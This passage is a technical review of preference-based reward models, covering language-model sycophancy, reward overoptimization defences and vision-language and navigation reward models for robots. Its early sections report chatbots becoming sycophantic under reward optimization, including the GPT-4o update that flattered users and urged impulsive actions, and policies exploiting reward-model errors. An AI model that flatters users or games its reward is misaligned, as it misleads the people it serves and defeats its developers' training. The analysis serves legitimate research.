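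Average scores are not enough to predict the result of strong optimization. A few replies that agree with the user can dominate the result if their scores are extremely high, even if replies that correct the user score higher on average.

To see how common the problem is, the researchers generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each of a set of prompts in which the user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged the chatbot's first answer. Public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. As n grew, best-of-n sampling increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others.

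Replacing human annotators with an AI model doesn't necessarily keep the learned reward from favoring sycophancy. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), Google's Gemma model labeled replies using Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. A reward model fitted to those labels still gave sycophancy a positive weight. This reward model used a written list of criteria, so the researchers could see the weight and propose constraining its sign. An ordinary reward head has no single weight for sycophancy that could be constrained this way.

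### The GPT-4o rollback

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the chatbot flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on April 28.

The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users rated single replies rather than comparing pairs, so the case isn't direct evidence about the Bradley-Terry model, but it shows what can happen when developers optimize a deployed chatbot for immediate approval. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings probably amplified the shift. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy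 in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

The ratings may not have been the only cause. The update also changed how the chatbot used memory and recent data, and OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have combined to cause the problem. OpenAI did not publish an experiment that separated their effects.

OpenAI's tests did not stop the release. Its offline evaluations generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. None of the evaluations required for a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the chatbot's behavior was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the positive results. The user trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as the new reward signal, so it was poorly suited to finding a fault in those ratings.

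### Why an accurate reward model can train a policy slowly

Reinforcement learning makes a reply more likely if it scores above the policy's average and less likely if it scores below. If a reward model gives the policy's likely replies nearly equal scores, the updates are therefore tiny, even if the model ranks replies perfectly.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this separation by the variance of the scores a reward model gives to a policy's own replies to a prompt. They prove that the training time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3. A variance a thousand times smaller makes this minimum time ten times longer.

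They tested the idea on a language model with 2.8 billion weights, using an existing reward model as the gold standard. They trained five proxy reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own replies and replies from the UltraFeedback dataset. They made a sixth by compressing the gold scores while keeping the replies in the same order. Multiplying all the scores by a constant would change the variance, so they first put every reward model on a common scale.

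| Reward model | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's replies | Accuracy on UltraFeedback replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's replies | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on UltraFeedback replies | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed gold scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Original gold scores | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed model raised the policy's gold score much more slowly than less accurate proxies did. For the first couple of passes through the data, one proxy worked better than training on the gold scores. Across the six reward models, the gold improvement after one pass had a correlation of 0.83 with variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own replies, and 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy. However, six models are a small sample, and one of them was built to have perfect accuracy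 and low variance.

Accuracy still matters. With longer training, the gold score leveled off sooner under the proxies and could start to fall. In another test, with public reward models, the one with the highest variance had the largest rise in its own score, but that rise did not carry over to the gold score because the model was inaccurate. For best-of-n, where only the order of the scores counts, a perfectly accurate reward model is always best.

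Variance also depends on the policy. A reward model may give clearly different scores to one chatbot's replies and nearly identical scores to another's. Razin and colleagues found that the best of four public reward models differed between chatbots, so developers can't rely on a single leaderboard to choose one.

### KL penalties, ensembles and pessimism

The KL penalty is the usual defense against overoptimization, but the evidence for it is modest. When Gao and colleagues varied the penalty, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from the original. The penalty made the policy stop sooner, much as ending training early would, but did not improve the policy at a given distance. They caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. KL divergence also increases with harmless changes of wording, while a small, targeted change can alter behavior a lot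 and barely increase it.

Developers can also train in rounds, refitting the reward model to fresh comparisons of the policy's current outputs, much as Christiano and colleagues did. Assuming for simplicity that the constants in their formula stay the same, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting a run into k rounds adds b × d × log k to the final gold score. Refitting corrects the errors that appear as outputs move away from the training data, but not the ordinary noise in the scores.

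An ensemble is a group of reward models trained separately on the same task. If they disagree about a reply, at least some of them are wrong, so developers can lower its score. They can average the scores, take the lowest, or subtract a multiple of the variance from the average. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three from one formula:

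pessimistic score = −β × log(average of exp(−r / β))

Here r is one reward model's score, and the average runs over the ensemble. The result approaches the plain average as β grows and the lowest score as β approaches zero. If the scores follow a normal distribution, it equals the average minus the variance divided by 2β.

Suppose eight of ten reward models give a reply a score of 2 and the other two give it −2. The plain average is 1.2.

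| β | Pessimistic score | Average minus variance / 2β |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| 1 | −0.46 | −0.22 |
| 0.25 | −1.60 | −4.49 |

The variance rule works well here when β is large. At β = 0.25, it gives a score far below the lowest score from any reward model in the ensemble. Variance estimates from small ensembles are also poor, with a typical error of about 71% for five models.

Hahami and colleagues ran no experiments, but they cite two 2024 studies in which ensembles reduced the exploitation of reward model errors. One of these, by Eisenstein and colleagues, also found that the reward models in an ensemble can share the same faults, and that taking the lowest score can do worse than averaging when the ensemble is small or its models are too similar. If ten reward models all learned from the same annotators to reward flattery, they will all give a flattering reply a high score,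 and the ensemble will not penalize it.

Developers can also make a single reward model pessimistic. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, start with an ordinary reward model and repeatedly use best-of-n sampling to find the replies it scores highest. They then train the model to lower those scores relative to a reference policy's replies, while still requiring it to predict the original preference labels. This should reduce high scores that the labels don't support and preserve the rest.

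On a standard summarization dataset, this raised the win rate of best-of-n summaries against human-written ones from 32.0% to 39.2%. The researchers then trained a policy with PPO and no KL penalty. It moved far from the original policy but still performed about as well as, or better than, DPO and other leading methods. This is good evidence that a large KL divergence isn't harmful in itself, at least for summaries. But the method still has to predict the annotators' labels, so we shouldn't expect it to remove a bias they share.

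A bias in the labels needs a more specific correction. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score of any reply that agrees with a false claim, and they calculate the smallest penalty that keeps optimization from increasing sycophancy. In the example where every agreeing reply scored 1 point too high, the penalty is 1 point. They did not train a policy with this penalty. The method needs a detector that recognizes agreement with a false claim, even when it is only implied. A policy trained against the detector may learn to exploit its mistakes too.

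## How does a vision-language model become a reward model for robots?

A vision-language model is a pretrained network that takes images or video together with text. Developers can use such a model to reward a robot in three ways. It can label preference pairs in place of a human annotator, and a smaller reward model then learns from those labels. It can score the robot's behavior directly, without further training. Or developers can build a reward model from it by fine-tuning on robot videos.

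All three approaches work without a program that tracks every object. Such a program can read a bowl's position from a simulator, but a real robot often has only camera images and an instruction such as "put the bowl on the table".

### From video frames to rewards

In most of these networks, an image encoder converts each video frame into a series of visual tokens, which are lists of numbers describing parts of the picture. These are combined with the instruction's tokens in one sequence. As with text, a reward head that reads the last token can score the whole clip. A head that reads a token after every frame gives a running score of the video so far.

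Annotators usually compare whole clips, but a robot's policy learns best from a reward at each step. When the Bradley-Terry model scores a clip by summing its step rewards, the comparisons may not determine how the total divides among the steps. Suppose a robot reaches for a bowl, lifts it and sets it down, and the clip's total is 2. The step rewards could be 0, 0 and 2, which rewards setting the bowl down, or 2, 0 and 0, which rewards reaching for it. Determining which is right requires other comparisons.

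Developers can give the policy one score when the episode ends, but the reinforcement learning algorithm then has to determine which of several hundred actions led to that score. Or they can run the reward model after every step, on the video so far. This gives frequent feedback, but a reward model trained on finished episodes may score unfinished ones inaccurately.

### Labeling pairs for a smaller reward model

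RL-VLM-F, a method from 2024, replaces the human annotator with a vision-language model. The model gets a description of the goal and two images from the robot's camera, and chooses the image in which the robot is closer to the goal. Because each option is a single image, the reward model fitted to these choices gives a reward for each step directly, but a single image doesn't show how the robot reached that state.

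Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026) tested the method in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and a simulated robot arm. In each of 200 rounds, the arm attempted a task for up to 500 steps. After 18 rounds of free exploration, they began drawing pairs of images at random from everything the arm had done. For each pair, they asked Luna for a written analysis in one query and a choice in another. They fitted the reward model to all the labels so far, used it to rescore the stored steps, and trained the policy on those scores.

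A vision-language model can also rank several images in one query, so the researchers compared pairwise preferences with rankings of three, four or five images. They trained on each ranking either as a whole, with the Plackett-Luce model, or as a set of separate Bradley-Terry pairs. The table shows the final policies' success rates, averaged over five training runs. The oracle is a reference policy trained with the simulator's knowledge of the task.

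| Labels and training method | Open a drawer | Close a door | Press a button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs, two queries each (RL-VLM-F) | 92% | 39% | 28% |
| Pairs, one query each | 89% | 39% | 38% |
| Rankings of four, Plackett-Luce | 86% | 48% | 41% |
| Rankings of four, split into pairs | 84% | 52% | 45% |
| Oracle | 86% | 100% | 88% |

A ranking of four images implies six pairs. The rankings therefore contained six times as many comparisons for the same number of labeled groups, but they brought no clear gain. The two ways of training on rankings did not differ significantly at any size after correcting for multiple tests, and the standard errors were as large as 22 percentage points. On the door and button tasks, the differences between methods were small compared with their gap to the oracle.

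Fewer queries made training unreliable. When the researchers cut the budget from four rankings of three images per round to one, the Plackett-Luce policies' average success on the drawer fell from 74% to 49%, and individual runs ranged from 0% to 85%.

These experiments gave the vision-language model favorable conditions. The researchers made the robot transparent so that it wouldn't block the view, positioned the camera for each task, and chose tasks whose completion is easy to see. The models they tried had trouble with grasping. In a preliminary test on a reaching task, the smaller open model Qwen3-VL-8B produced no successful policies.

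Labels may be much worse on ordinary robot videos. *ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 mini with RL-VLM-F's prompt and the last frames from pairs of real recordings. When both robots had attempted the same task with different success, the model picked the better attempt 55.5% of the time. When they had attempted different tasks, it picked the one that matched the instruction 65.1% of the time. The prompt also lets the model answer that there is no discernible difference, which may have lowered both figures.

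A reward model fitted to many such labels can average out random mistakes, though not consistent ones. *VLM-AR3L* (2026) reports that a small comparison model trained on a vision-language model's labels led to better policies, and took less compute to run, than querying the vision-language model at every step. The method also discards inconsistent judgments, and performance dropped notably without this step.

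### Scoring behavior without training

The simplest way to get a reward directly uses a model such as CLIP, which has one encoder for images and another for text. Each encoder produces a list of numbers, and pretraining makes the two lists similar when a caption fits a picture. If v is the list for the current camera image and w is the list for the goal, the reward is their cosine similarity:

reward = (v · w) / (|v| × |w|)

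It equals 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and decreases as they diverge. The policy receives this number at every step, and nobody has to label anything.

Koussios, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* that such rewards can collapse after minor visual changes and may ignore obvious facts about a task. When a robot balances a pole, for instance, a 15-degree lean to the left is as good as one to the right, but the two images may get different rewards. The researchers fine-tuned the image encoder to respect such symmetries, or to make the reward change in proportion to the robot's state.

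They then trained the same backbone on preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss. Matching their method required from 670 pairs for a simple driving task to 13,516 for a robot arm reaching for a target. The result depends on a good starting point, because the researchers had already partly fitted the backbone to the true rewards. They also had to choose suitable symmetries for each task by hand.

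Larger models can answer questions about a video. GVL shuffles the frames and prompts the model to estimate how far the task has progressed in each. The shuffling prevents the model from scoring frames higher based only on their order. TOPReward prompts the model to judge whether the robot completes the task and uses the probability of the answer "true" as the score.

Liang and colleagues tested GVL and TOPReward on recordings of failed, partly successful and successful attempts at the same tasks. They measured rank correlation, which is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. GVL scored 0.19 and TOPReward 0.13, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their own fine-tuned model, Robometer, scored 0.64.

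### Robometer

Robometer's backbone is Qwen3-VL-4B, an open vision-language model with about four billion weights. In training, the network takes an instruction and two videos of eight frames each. Robometer inserts a progress token after every frame of the first video and a preference token after the second video. Small heads turn these tokens into three outputs, each with its own loss.

| Output | What the head reads | Training target |
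|---|---|---|
| Progress | The progress token after each frame of the first video | Rises evenly to 1 in a successful demonstration |
| Success | The same tokens | 0 before the robot completes the task, 1 afterward |
| Preference | The preference token after both videos | The video that better follows the instruction |

The total loss is the sum of the three. The progress target for frame t of a successful clip with T frames is t/T, so the sixth of eight frames gets 0.75. These targets assume that an expert makes steady progress, which is only roughly true. The head predicts a probability distribution over ten levels between 0 and 1, and the mean of that distribution is the reward.

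Failed attempts usually have no such target, since a robot may get halfway, drop the object and start again. The researchers can still use these videos with the preference loss, because it only requires knowing that the failure was worse than a success.

Once trained, Robometer needs just one video. Its progress score is the policy's reward at each step, and its success output can end the episode. The preference head isn't used to compute this reward, so comparisons affect it only through the backbone, which all three losses train.

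The training data contains 1,059,370 trajectories from 21 types of robot, along with some videos of people. During training, the researchers' software builds pairs from these videos in three ways:

- It pairs an expert demonstration with a failed attempt at the same task, or a more complete attempt with a less complete one.
- It pairs videos of two different tasks and picks one of the instructions. The video that matches the instruction wins, and the other gets a progress target of zero.
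- It plays part of a successful video forward and then backward, as if the robot were undoing its work. The ordinary forward version wins.

Most of these pairs do not come from human judgments. The main source of human ratings is RoboArena, a project in which people run and score robot policies, and its 12,379 trajectories make up about 1.2% of the total. Even there, people score single attempts rather than choosing between two videos, and the software turns the scores into pairs. In another dataset, a vision-language model labeled which attempts had succeeded. Robometer therefore learns from the pairs that finishing the task is better than failing, doing something else or undoing it. The pairs contain little information about which of two successful attempts people would prefer.

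Liang and colleagues measured how much the pairs help, using recordings from new scenes at three universities. A version trained only on progress had a rank correlation of 0.31. Adding pairs that involved no failed attempts raised it to 0.54, and adding the failures raised it to 0.64. Removing the rewound videos lowered it the most, to 0.48. It fell to 0.56 without the wrong-instruction pairs and to 0.59 without the pairs of better and worse attempts.

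Their other main measure is reward alignment, the correlation between predicted reward and elapsed time in successful videos. It stayed between 0.93 and 0.95 as they added the pairs and then the failures, but fell to 0.86 without the rewound videos. A reward that only counted frames would score perfectly on this measure, so rank correlation is the harder test.

### Scoring videos separately or together

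A Bradley-Terry model scores each video separately and subtracts one score from the other. Robometer's preference head computes a single number, z, from both videos at once. The loss has the same form, −log σ(z) when the first video is the better one, but z replaces the score gap. The researchers also trained a version with the Bradley-Terry loss:

| Preference loss | Reward alignment | Rank correlation |
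|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, one score per video | 0.862 | 0.325 |
| One choice based on both videos | 0.948 | 0.655 |

(The paper's table gives 0.945 and 0.643 for the second row.) If there are no ties, these rank correlations mean the Bradley-Terry version ordered about 66% of pairs correctly and the joint version about 83%.

Liang and colleagues attribute the difference to how the backbone processes its input. When both videos are in the same sequence, tokens from the second can attend to tokens from the first, so the network can directly compare details such as how far each robot opened a drawer. With Bradley-Terry, the network reduces each video to a single number separately, and the loss compares only those numbers. The researchers suggest that this makes training more sensitive to how scores are calibrated from one batch to the next.

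This explanation is plausible, but the size of the difference is odd. The Bradley-Terry version has a rank correlation of 0.325, barely above the 0.31 of the version trained without comparisons. Christiano and colleagues got useful rewards from a few hundred comparisons with a similar loss, so we should expect the network to learn something from a million trajectories. The problem may be how this loss interacted with the other two, rather than the Bradley-Terry formula.

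The test is also weak evidence about systems trained only on human pairs. In those systems the Bradley-Terry score is the reward, while Robometer's reward comes from a progress head trained on its own targets. Human pairs also contain disagreements and small differences in quality that automatically built pairs mostly lack. The researchers did not report training any policy with the Bradley-Terry version.

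A joint head also couldn't supply the reward in a system without progress labels. It chooses between two videos without scoring either, so a policy would have no reward to maximize. Its choices can also form cycles, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A. In one experiment, the researchers used the preference head to rank 615 short clips by comparing every pair, which takes 188,805 comparisons. Scoring each clip separately would take only 615 evaluations.

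Comparisons between published reward models usually mix up the loss with the backbone and the data. Roy, Barbeau and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Learning Objectives of Vision-Language Reward Models*, therefore trained one backbone, SigLIP2, with six different objectives on the same 132 expert demonstrations. SigLIP2 scores an image by its similarity to the instruction, as CLIP does. The simplest objective, called the triplet loss, takes an earlier and a later image from a demonstration:

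loss = max(0, α − (later image's score − earlier image's score))

Like the Bradley-Terry loss, it depends only on a score gap. But it drops to zero once the gap reaches the margin α, whereas the Bradley-Terry loss keeps decreasing as the gap grows.

The researchers then tested whether each model ranked pairs of moments in the same order as the true reward, using three tasks it had not trained on. The model trained with the triplet loss did so 68.9% of the time. The next best objective, a combination of two more complicated losses, reached 66.4%, and the backbone without fine-tuning reached 46.9%, slightly worse than guessing. On expert demonstrations of opening a door, none of the objectives produced scores that rose reliably as the robot progressed.

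The study supports simple ranking losses, but it did not test the Bradley-Terry loss or use human preferences. It also did not train any policies, so a lead of 2.5 percentage points may not improve a robot's performance.

### Scores from 1 to 5

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen vision-language models without comparisons, training them to watch a full episode and rate the robot's progress from 1 to 5. Each rating is meant to mean the same thing for every task, unlike a score learned only from comparisons within each task.

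They chose a five-level scale after comparing three reward models on three simulated tasks. One predicted only success or failure, another predicted progress as a continuous number, and the third predicted progress in five levels. Policies trained with either progress model learned almost as fast as policies trained on the true reward, while those trained on predicted success did significantly worse. Five levels worked about as well as a continuous number and are easier for people to label consistently.

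Public robot datasets consist mostly of successes, so the researchers made examples of failure from them. They kept a video but replaced its instruction with one the robot had not followed, or had only nearly followed. They also cut videos short, so the robot appeared to stop partway through. The resulting training set has about 45,000 episodes.

On the researchers' benchmark of 2,831 episodes, the eight-billion-parameter RoboReward model was off by 0.67 points on average, and the four-billion-parameter one by 0.85. Liang and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter version of Robometer on the same data, and it was off by 0.75. Adding comparisons to the training can therefore improve absolute scores as well as rankings.

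Scores and comparisons often contradict each other, even when they come from the same model. In *TrustRoboReward*, Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 mini rate RoboReward's videos from 1 to 5 and also compare them in pairs. They did the same with answers to questions about the videos. In 20.15% of the pairs, the video or answer that won the comparison had the lower rating. A reward model trained on both kinds of label would get conflicting signals from these pairs.

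The researchers solve this by keeping the comparisons and editing the ratings. Suppose the comparisons rank four videos from worst to best, and their ratings in that order are 1, 3, 2 and 5. The middle two ratings are the wrong way round. The method replaces both with their average, 2.5, and rounds it up to 3, so the ratings become 1, 3, 3 and 5. Before rounding, this is the smallest change, measured by the sum of squares, that makes the ratings follow the order. The method always removes every reversal, but it can leave two videos tied when one of them clearly won the comparison.

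Editing the ratings makes sense only if the comparisons are more reliable. On 1,000 test examples, the trained model's pairwise choices correlated with human preferences at 0.55, and its ratings at 0.42. The other models' pairwise choices also correlated more strongly than their ratings.

A model trained on the original labels gave ratings that agreed with its choices 64.8% of the time. Training on all the comparisons but only the ratings that had needed no editing raised this to 67.1%, and then reinforcement learning on the edited ratings raised it to 71.9%. Overall accuracy rose only from 77.1% to 78.0%, so the method mainly makes the model more consistent.

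Wang and colleagues also used the model to optimize a system that generates robot videos. Human judges preferred the resulting videos to those from a system optimized with RoboReward in about 69% of 68 comparisons. But the system predicts what a robot's camera would record and does not control a robot, so this is only indirect evidence about policies.

### How well the trained policies work

In simulation, more accurate reward models tend to train better policies. Lee and colleagues compared reward models at different stages of training and found a correlation of 0.83 between a model's accuracy on unseen episodes and the success of the policy trained with it. On a real robot, policies trained with their larger reward model were more successful than those trained with Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, and came much closer to the results with human rewards.

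Liang and colleagues ran the most detailed test on a real robot. They started from π₀, a pretrained policy that turns a camera image, an instruction and random noise into movements. They left π₀ unchanged and trained a smaller policy to choose the noise, which steers the robot toward certain movements. Each run lasted 10,000 steps, or about 40 minutes. The reward model scored every step and determined when the robot had finished, and people only put the objects back. The table shows success rates over 20 trials.

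| Task | π₀ before training | Trained with RoboReward | Trained with Robometer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move a bowl from a dish rack to the table | 20% | 55% | 85% |
| Put corn in a pot, then put the lid on | 20% | 20% | 70% |

On the bowl task, the two reward models led to 17 and 11 successes, a difference that could be due to chance. The difference on the corn task is much harder to explain by chance.

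RoboReward often gave the top score when the robot moved an object other than the bowl, which ended the episode and reinforced the mistake. Of its 51 reports of success, 45 were false, while all 18 of Robometer's were correct. The corn often landed near the pot instead of in it, and RoboReward often scored that as a success too. The comparison put RoboReward at a disadvantage because it had been trained to rate finished episodes but here had to rate unfinished ones, and because the researchers used its smaller version.

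The researchers subtracted 1 point from Robometer's progress score at every step until the task was complete. With the progress score alone, a robot that hovered at a score of 0.9 for 100 steps would have collected 90 points, far more than it could earn by finishing the task and ending the episode. With the subtraction, hovering loses 0.1 points per step, so finishing is the better choice.

Robometer also helped when the robot learned from existing recordings. In two tasks that mixed expert demonstrations with failures, policies trained on its rewards succeeded 2.4 times as often as those trained with the best alternative. In another experiment, the researchers used it to select useful clips from unlabeled recordings, and policies that imitated those clips succeeded 4.5 times as often as policies that imitated clips chosen by the best alternative method.

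These tasks mostly involve moving one object to the right place, and such reward models may work best on tasks of this kind. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, compared three of them with human rankings from RoboArena: GVL, a fine-tuned model called Robo-Dopamine, and ReWiND, an earlier model that also learns from rewound videos. The models ranked 72% to 77% of pairs in the same order as people did when the robot picked up and placed an object, but only 52% to 62% when the task involved using a tool. All three tended to give high rewards to attempts that people had rated poorly. Including videos of real failures in GVL's prompt moved its rankings closer to the human ones.

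## How well do rewards learned from preferences work in robot navigation?

A robot crossing a lobby can usually reach its goal by several paths, which differ in how close they pass to walls and people, how smoothly the robot moves and whose way it blocks. Robometer's training pairs mostly contrast finishing a task with failing at it, but in navigation people can compare several paths that all reach the goal.

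These differences are hard to write as a formula because they depend on the scene. *From Obstacles to Etiquette* (Fang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. A robot should stay well away from someone cleaning a glass wall from a ladder, in case they fall, and it shouldn't pass between a photographer and the person posing, even if there is plenty of room. *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (Sethuraman, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) adds that preferences can change with the type of room and the objects in it.

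Fixed rules can also penalize good behavior. *DriveCritic* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined a standard score for self-driving cars, which gives no credit for lane keeping if the car is more than half a meter from the center of its lane for over two seconds. Trained human drivers averaged only 0.87 out of 1 on this measure, partly because they moved over to pass stopped vehicles. A person can recognize such a maneuver as sensible without being able to write a rule for it.

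People can also rate single paths. Bachiller-Burgos, Bernardet and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Data-Driven Metrics for Social Robot Navigation Benchmarking*, collected ratings of 4,402 paths, nearly all of them simulated, and fitted a score to the ratings. An advantage of comparing paths on the same camera image is that only the path differs.

### Four paths on one image

Seneviratne, An and colleagues (2026), in *CHOP*, collected more than a million such comparisons. They started from SCAND, a set of recordings in which people steered robots by remote control around a university campus. Each recording shows only what the operator did, including joystick errors and delays, so the researchers added alternatives. For each camera image there are four candidate paths:

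- the recorded path
- the same path rotated clockwise
- the same path rotated counterclockwise
- a path based on an annotator's advice to keep further left, further right or neither

Annotators then picked the safer or more appropriate of two paths drawn over the image, considering clearance, collision risk, people nearby and progress toward the goal. Four paths form six pairs. Eight annotators took part, with two labeling each image.

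The dataset has 187,920 images and 1,127,520 pairs, exactly six pairs per image, so the total appears to include the pairs that annotators labeled "both bad" or "no preference", which the researchers left out of training. The paper doesn't report how many pairs they left out, or how they combined the labels when two annotators disagreed. The images come from 124 recordings, about 1,500 per recording, so many of them must look almost identical, and the pairs provide far fewer than a million independent judgments.

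Two annotators agreed 79.3% of the time. The paper also gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.72, which measures agreement beyond chance:

kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The two figures imply a chance agreement of 26%. Chance agreement would be about 50% for a choice between two paths, so the figures must describe a choice with around four outcomes. If those were the four answers on the annotation form, annotators gave the two excluded answers roughly a third of the time or more. The figures might instead show how often two annotators had the same favorite among the four paths, but the paper doesn't specify which of these was measured.

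### How CHOP scores a path

CHOP's reward model takes a camera image and a path, which is a list of points on the ground called waypoints. DINOv3, a vision-only image encoder, turns the image into a grid of features. Training did not change DINOv3's weights.

The rest of the model is small. It converts each waypoint into a vector of 128 numbers, which it uses to predict a location in the image and 16 nearby places to read features from. It combines these features with the waypoint's vector. Another layer then shares information between the waypoints, and the model averages the results and turns them into one score for the path. The researchers trained it with the standard Bradley-Terry loss on pairs of paths over the same image. Because the model scores each path as a whole, they didn't have to divide the score among separate moments.

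The model learns where in the image to read, and no formula ties that location to the ground the robot would cross. Reading around a learned location was still more accurate on validation pairs (87.7%) than attending to the whole image (84.6%). Each figure comes from a single training run.

On 25 held-out test recordings, accuracy was 83.0% and the average loss was 0.453. A model with the same accuracy that always gave its preferred path an 83% chance of winning would have had almost the same loss, 0.456. The sizes of the score gaps therefore added very little information on new recordings. They added more on the validation pairs, where the loss was 0.316, compared with 0.374 for a model with the same accuracy and constant confidence. The sizes matter in the next step, when the policy trains on the score.

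Two other features of the design make the accuracy harder to interpret. The reward model doesn't receive the robot's goal, although annotators considered progress toward it, so the goal is hidden context. Two of the four candidates are also rotated copies, which a model might recognize by their shape alone. The researchers did not test a version without the image, so we can't tell how much of the accuracy depends on the scene.

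### Imitating the winner or maximizing the reward

The researchers used the labels to adapt three existing navigation policies, each of which uses the camera view and a goal to predict a short path. GNM and ViNT are vision-only policies trained on recordings from many kinds of robot. OmniVLA is a vision-language policy that can also take goals in words. The reward model uses no language, even when the researchers use it to train OmniVLA.

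They made three versions of each policy. The baseline learned to imitate the recorded path. The second version learned to imitate the winning path, meaning the candidate that won the most comparisons on each image. The third version learned from the reward model, using this loss:

loss = −R(image, path) + (β / 2K) × (sum of squared distances between the new and original waypoints)

R is the learned score, K is the number of waypoints, and the original waypoints come from the policy before this training. (The paper's version also adds the score of the original path, which is a constant and has no effect on training.)

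The second term serves the same purpose as the KL penalty in RLHF. These policies output a single path, so there are no probabilities to compare. But if each waypoint were the mean of a normal distribution with variance 1, half the squared distance between two waypoints would equal the KL divergence between their distributions.

We can see what the loss rewards by supposing that the policy can place every waypoint freely. The loss is then lowest where its slope is zero, which gives:

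new waypoint = original waypoint + (K / β) × (slope of the score at the new waypoint)

Each waypoint moves in the direction that raises the score, and it moves further when the slope is steeper or β is smaller. Training can calculate these slopes directly because the reward model is a neural network that takes the path as an input. This is more efficient than trial and error, but any errors in the slopes also affect how the waypoints move. The reward model learned from only four paths per image. The paper doesn't report the value of β.

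Imitation has a different weakness. When paths tie for the most wins, the policy imitates the one based on the annotator's advice, if that path is among them. A pair labeled "both bad" gives neither path a win. So if an annotator labeled all six pairs "both bad", all four paths would tie at zero, and under the rule as described, the policy would learn to imitate a path the annotator had rejected.

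### Near-collisions on recorded images

The researchers first tested the policies on the 25 set-aside recordings. They counted a near-collision whenever a predicted path came within one robot's width of an obstacle. They measured distances with LiDAR, a laser sensor whose data neither the policies nor the reward model received.

| Policy | Imitates the recorded path | Imitates the winning path | Trained on the reward |
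|---|---|---|---|
| GNM | 5,529 | 2,219 | 2,156 |
| ViNT | 5,192 | 3,848 | 3,497 |
| OmniVLA | 2,453 | 897 | 845 |

The LiDAR measurements are the paper's best evidence that the preference labels improve safety. They are independent of the learned score, so a policy could not have produced these results merely by exploiting the reward model's errors. Average clearance also rose for all three policies, for instance from 2.76 to 3.16 meters for OmniVLA trained on the reward.

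Most of the benefit came from having a better path to imitate. Imitating the winning path achieved 98% of the reward-trained version's reduction in near-collisions for GNM, 97% for OmniVLA and 79% for ViNT. The paper doesn't give the total number of predicted paths, so we can't convert the near-collision counts to rates. The robot also doesn't drive the predicted paths in this test, so one bad prediction can't lead to another.

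### 135 runs with a real robot

The researchers then ran the policies on a four-legged robot in three places. In an open indoor area, a pedestrian blocked the direct route. In a corridor with glass walls and pillars, pedestrians approached from either side. In a narrow passage between desks, two pedestrians approached one after the other. The robot's controller followed the predicted path and had no obstacle avoidance of its own.

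The experiment covered three versions of each of three policies, with each version run five times in each of three places, for a total of 135 runs. The paper reports averages for each group of five runs. The table converts these to totals over the three places, so each cell covers 15 runs. An event is a physical contact or a safety intervention.

| Policy | Imitates the recorded path | Imitates the winning path | Trained on the reward |
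|---|---|---|---|
| GNM | 3 successes, 18 events | 8 successes, 8 events | 9 successes, 7.5 events |
| ViNT | 2 successes, 14 events | 3 successes, 15 events | 4 successes, no events |
| OmniVLA | 4 successes, 11 events | 11 successes, 1 event | 12 successes, 2 events |
| All three | 9 successes, 43 events | 22 successes, 24 events | 25 successes, 9.5 events |

The preference labels clearly helped, since the rise from 9 successes in 45 runs to 22 is hard to explain by chance. The further rise to 25 could easily be chance, so these runs don't show that training on the reward gets the robot to its goal more often than imitating the winner.

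Policies trained on the reward had fewer collision events in total than policies that imitated the winning path, but only because of ViNT, which went from 15 events to none. ViNT still reached the goal in only 4 of 15 runs. The other two policies together had 9 events with imitation and 9.5 with the reward.

Events increased in some places. When ViNT imitated the winning path, its events rose from 5 to 9 in the corridor and from 4 to 6 between the desks. In the open area, the baseline OmniVLA had no events, but it had one after each kind of preference training. After training on the reward, it also had one event in the corridor, where all five runs counted as successes.

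Some of the published figures can't be right. The half event in the table comes from a reported average of 1.10 events per run for GNM in the corridor, but a whole number of events over five runs can't average 1.10. For OmniVLA trained on the reward, the paper reports that the robot reached its goal in 40% of runs in the open area but completed only 20% of the route on average. Two completed routes out of five would alone bring that average to about 40%. The headline improvement of 42.9% in path completion includes the 20% figure, so if that figure is a misprint, the true improvement is probably larger.

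Clearance in the real runs is also hard to interpret. In the open area, the paper reports an average minimum clearance of 4.19 meters for ViNT's baseline, along with one collision or intervention per run. But a run with a collision has a minimum clearance of zero. The figure may instead be the distance to the nearest obstacle averaged over the whole run, which would be a poor measure of how close the robot came to hitting something.

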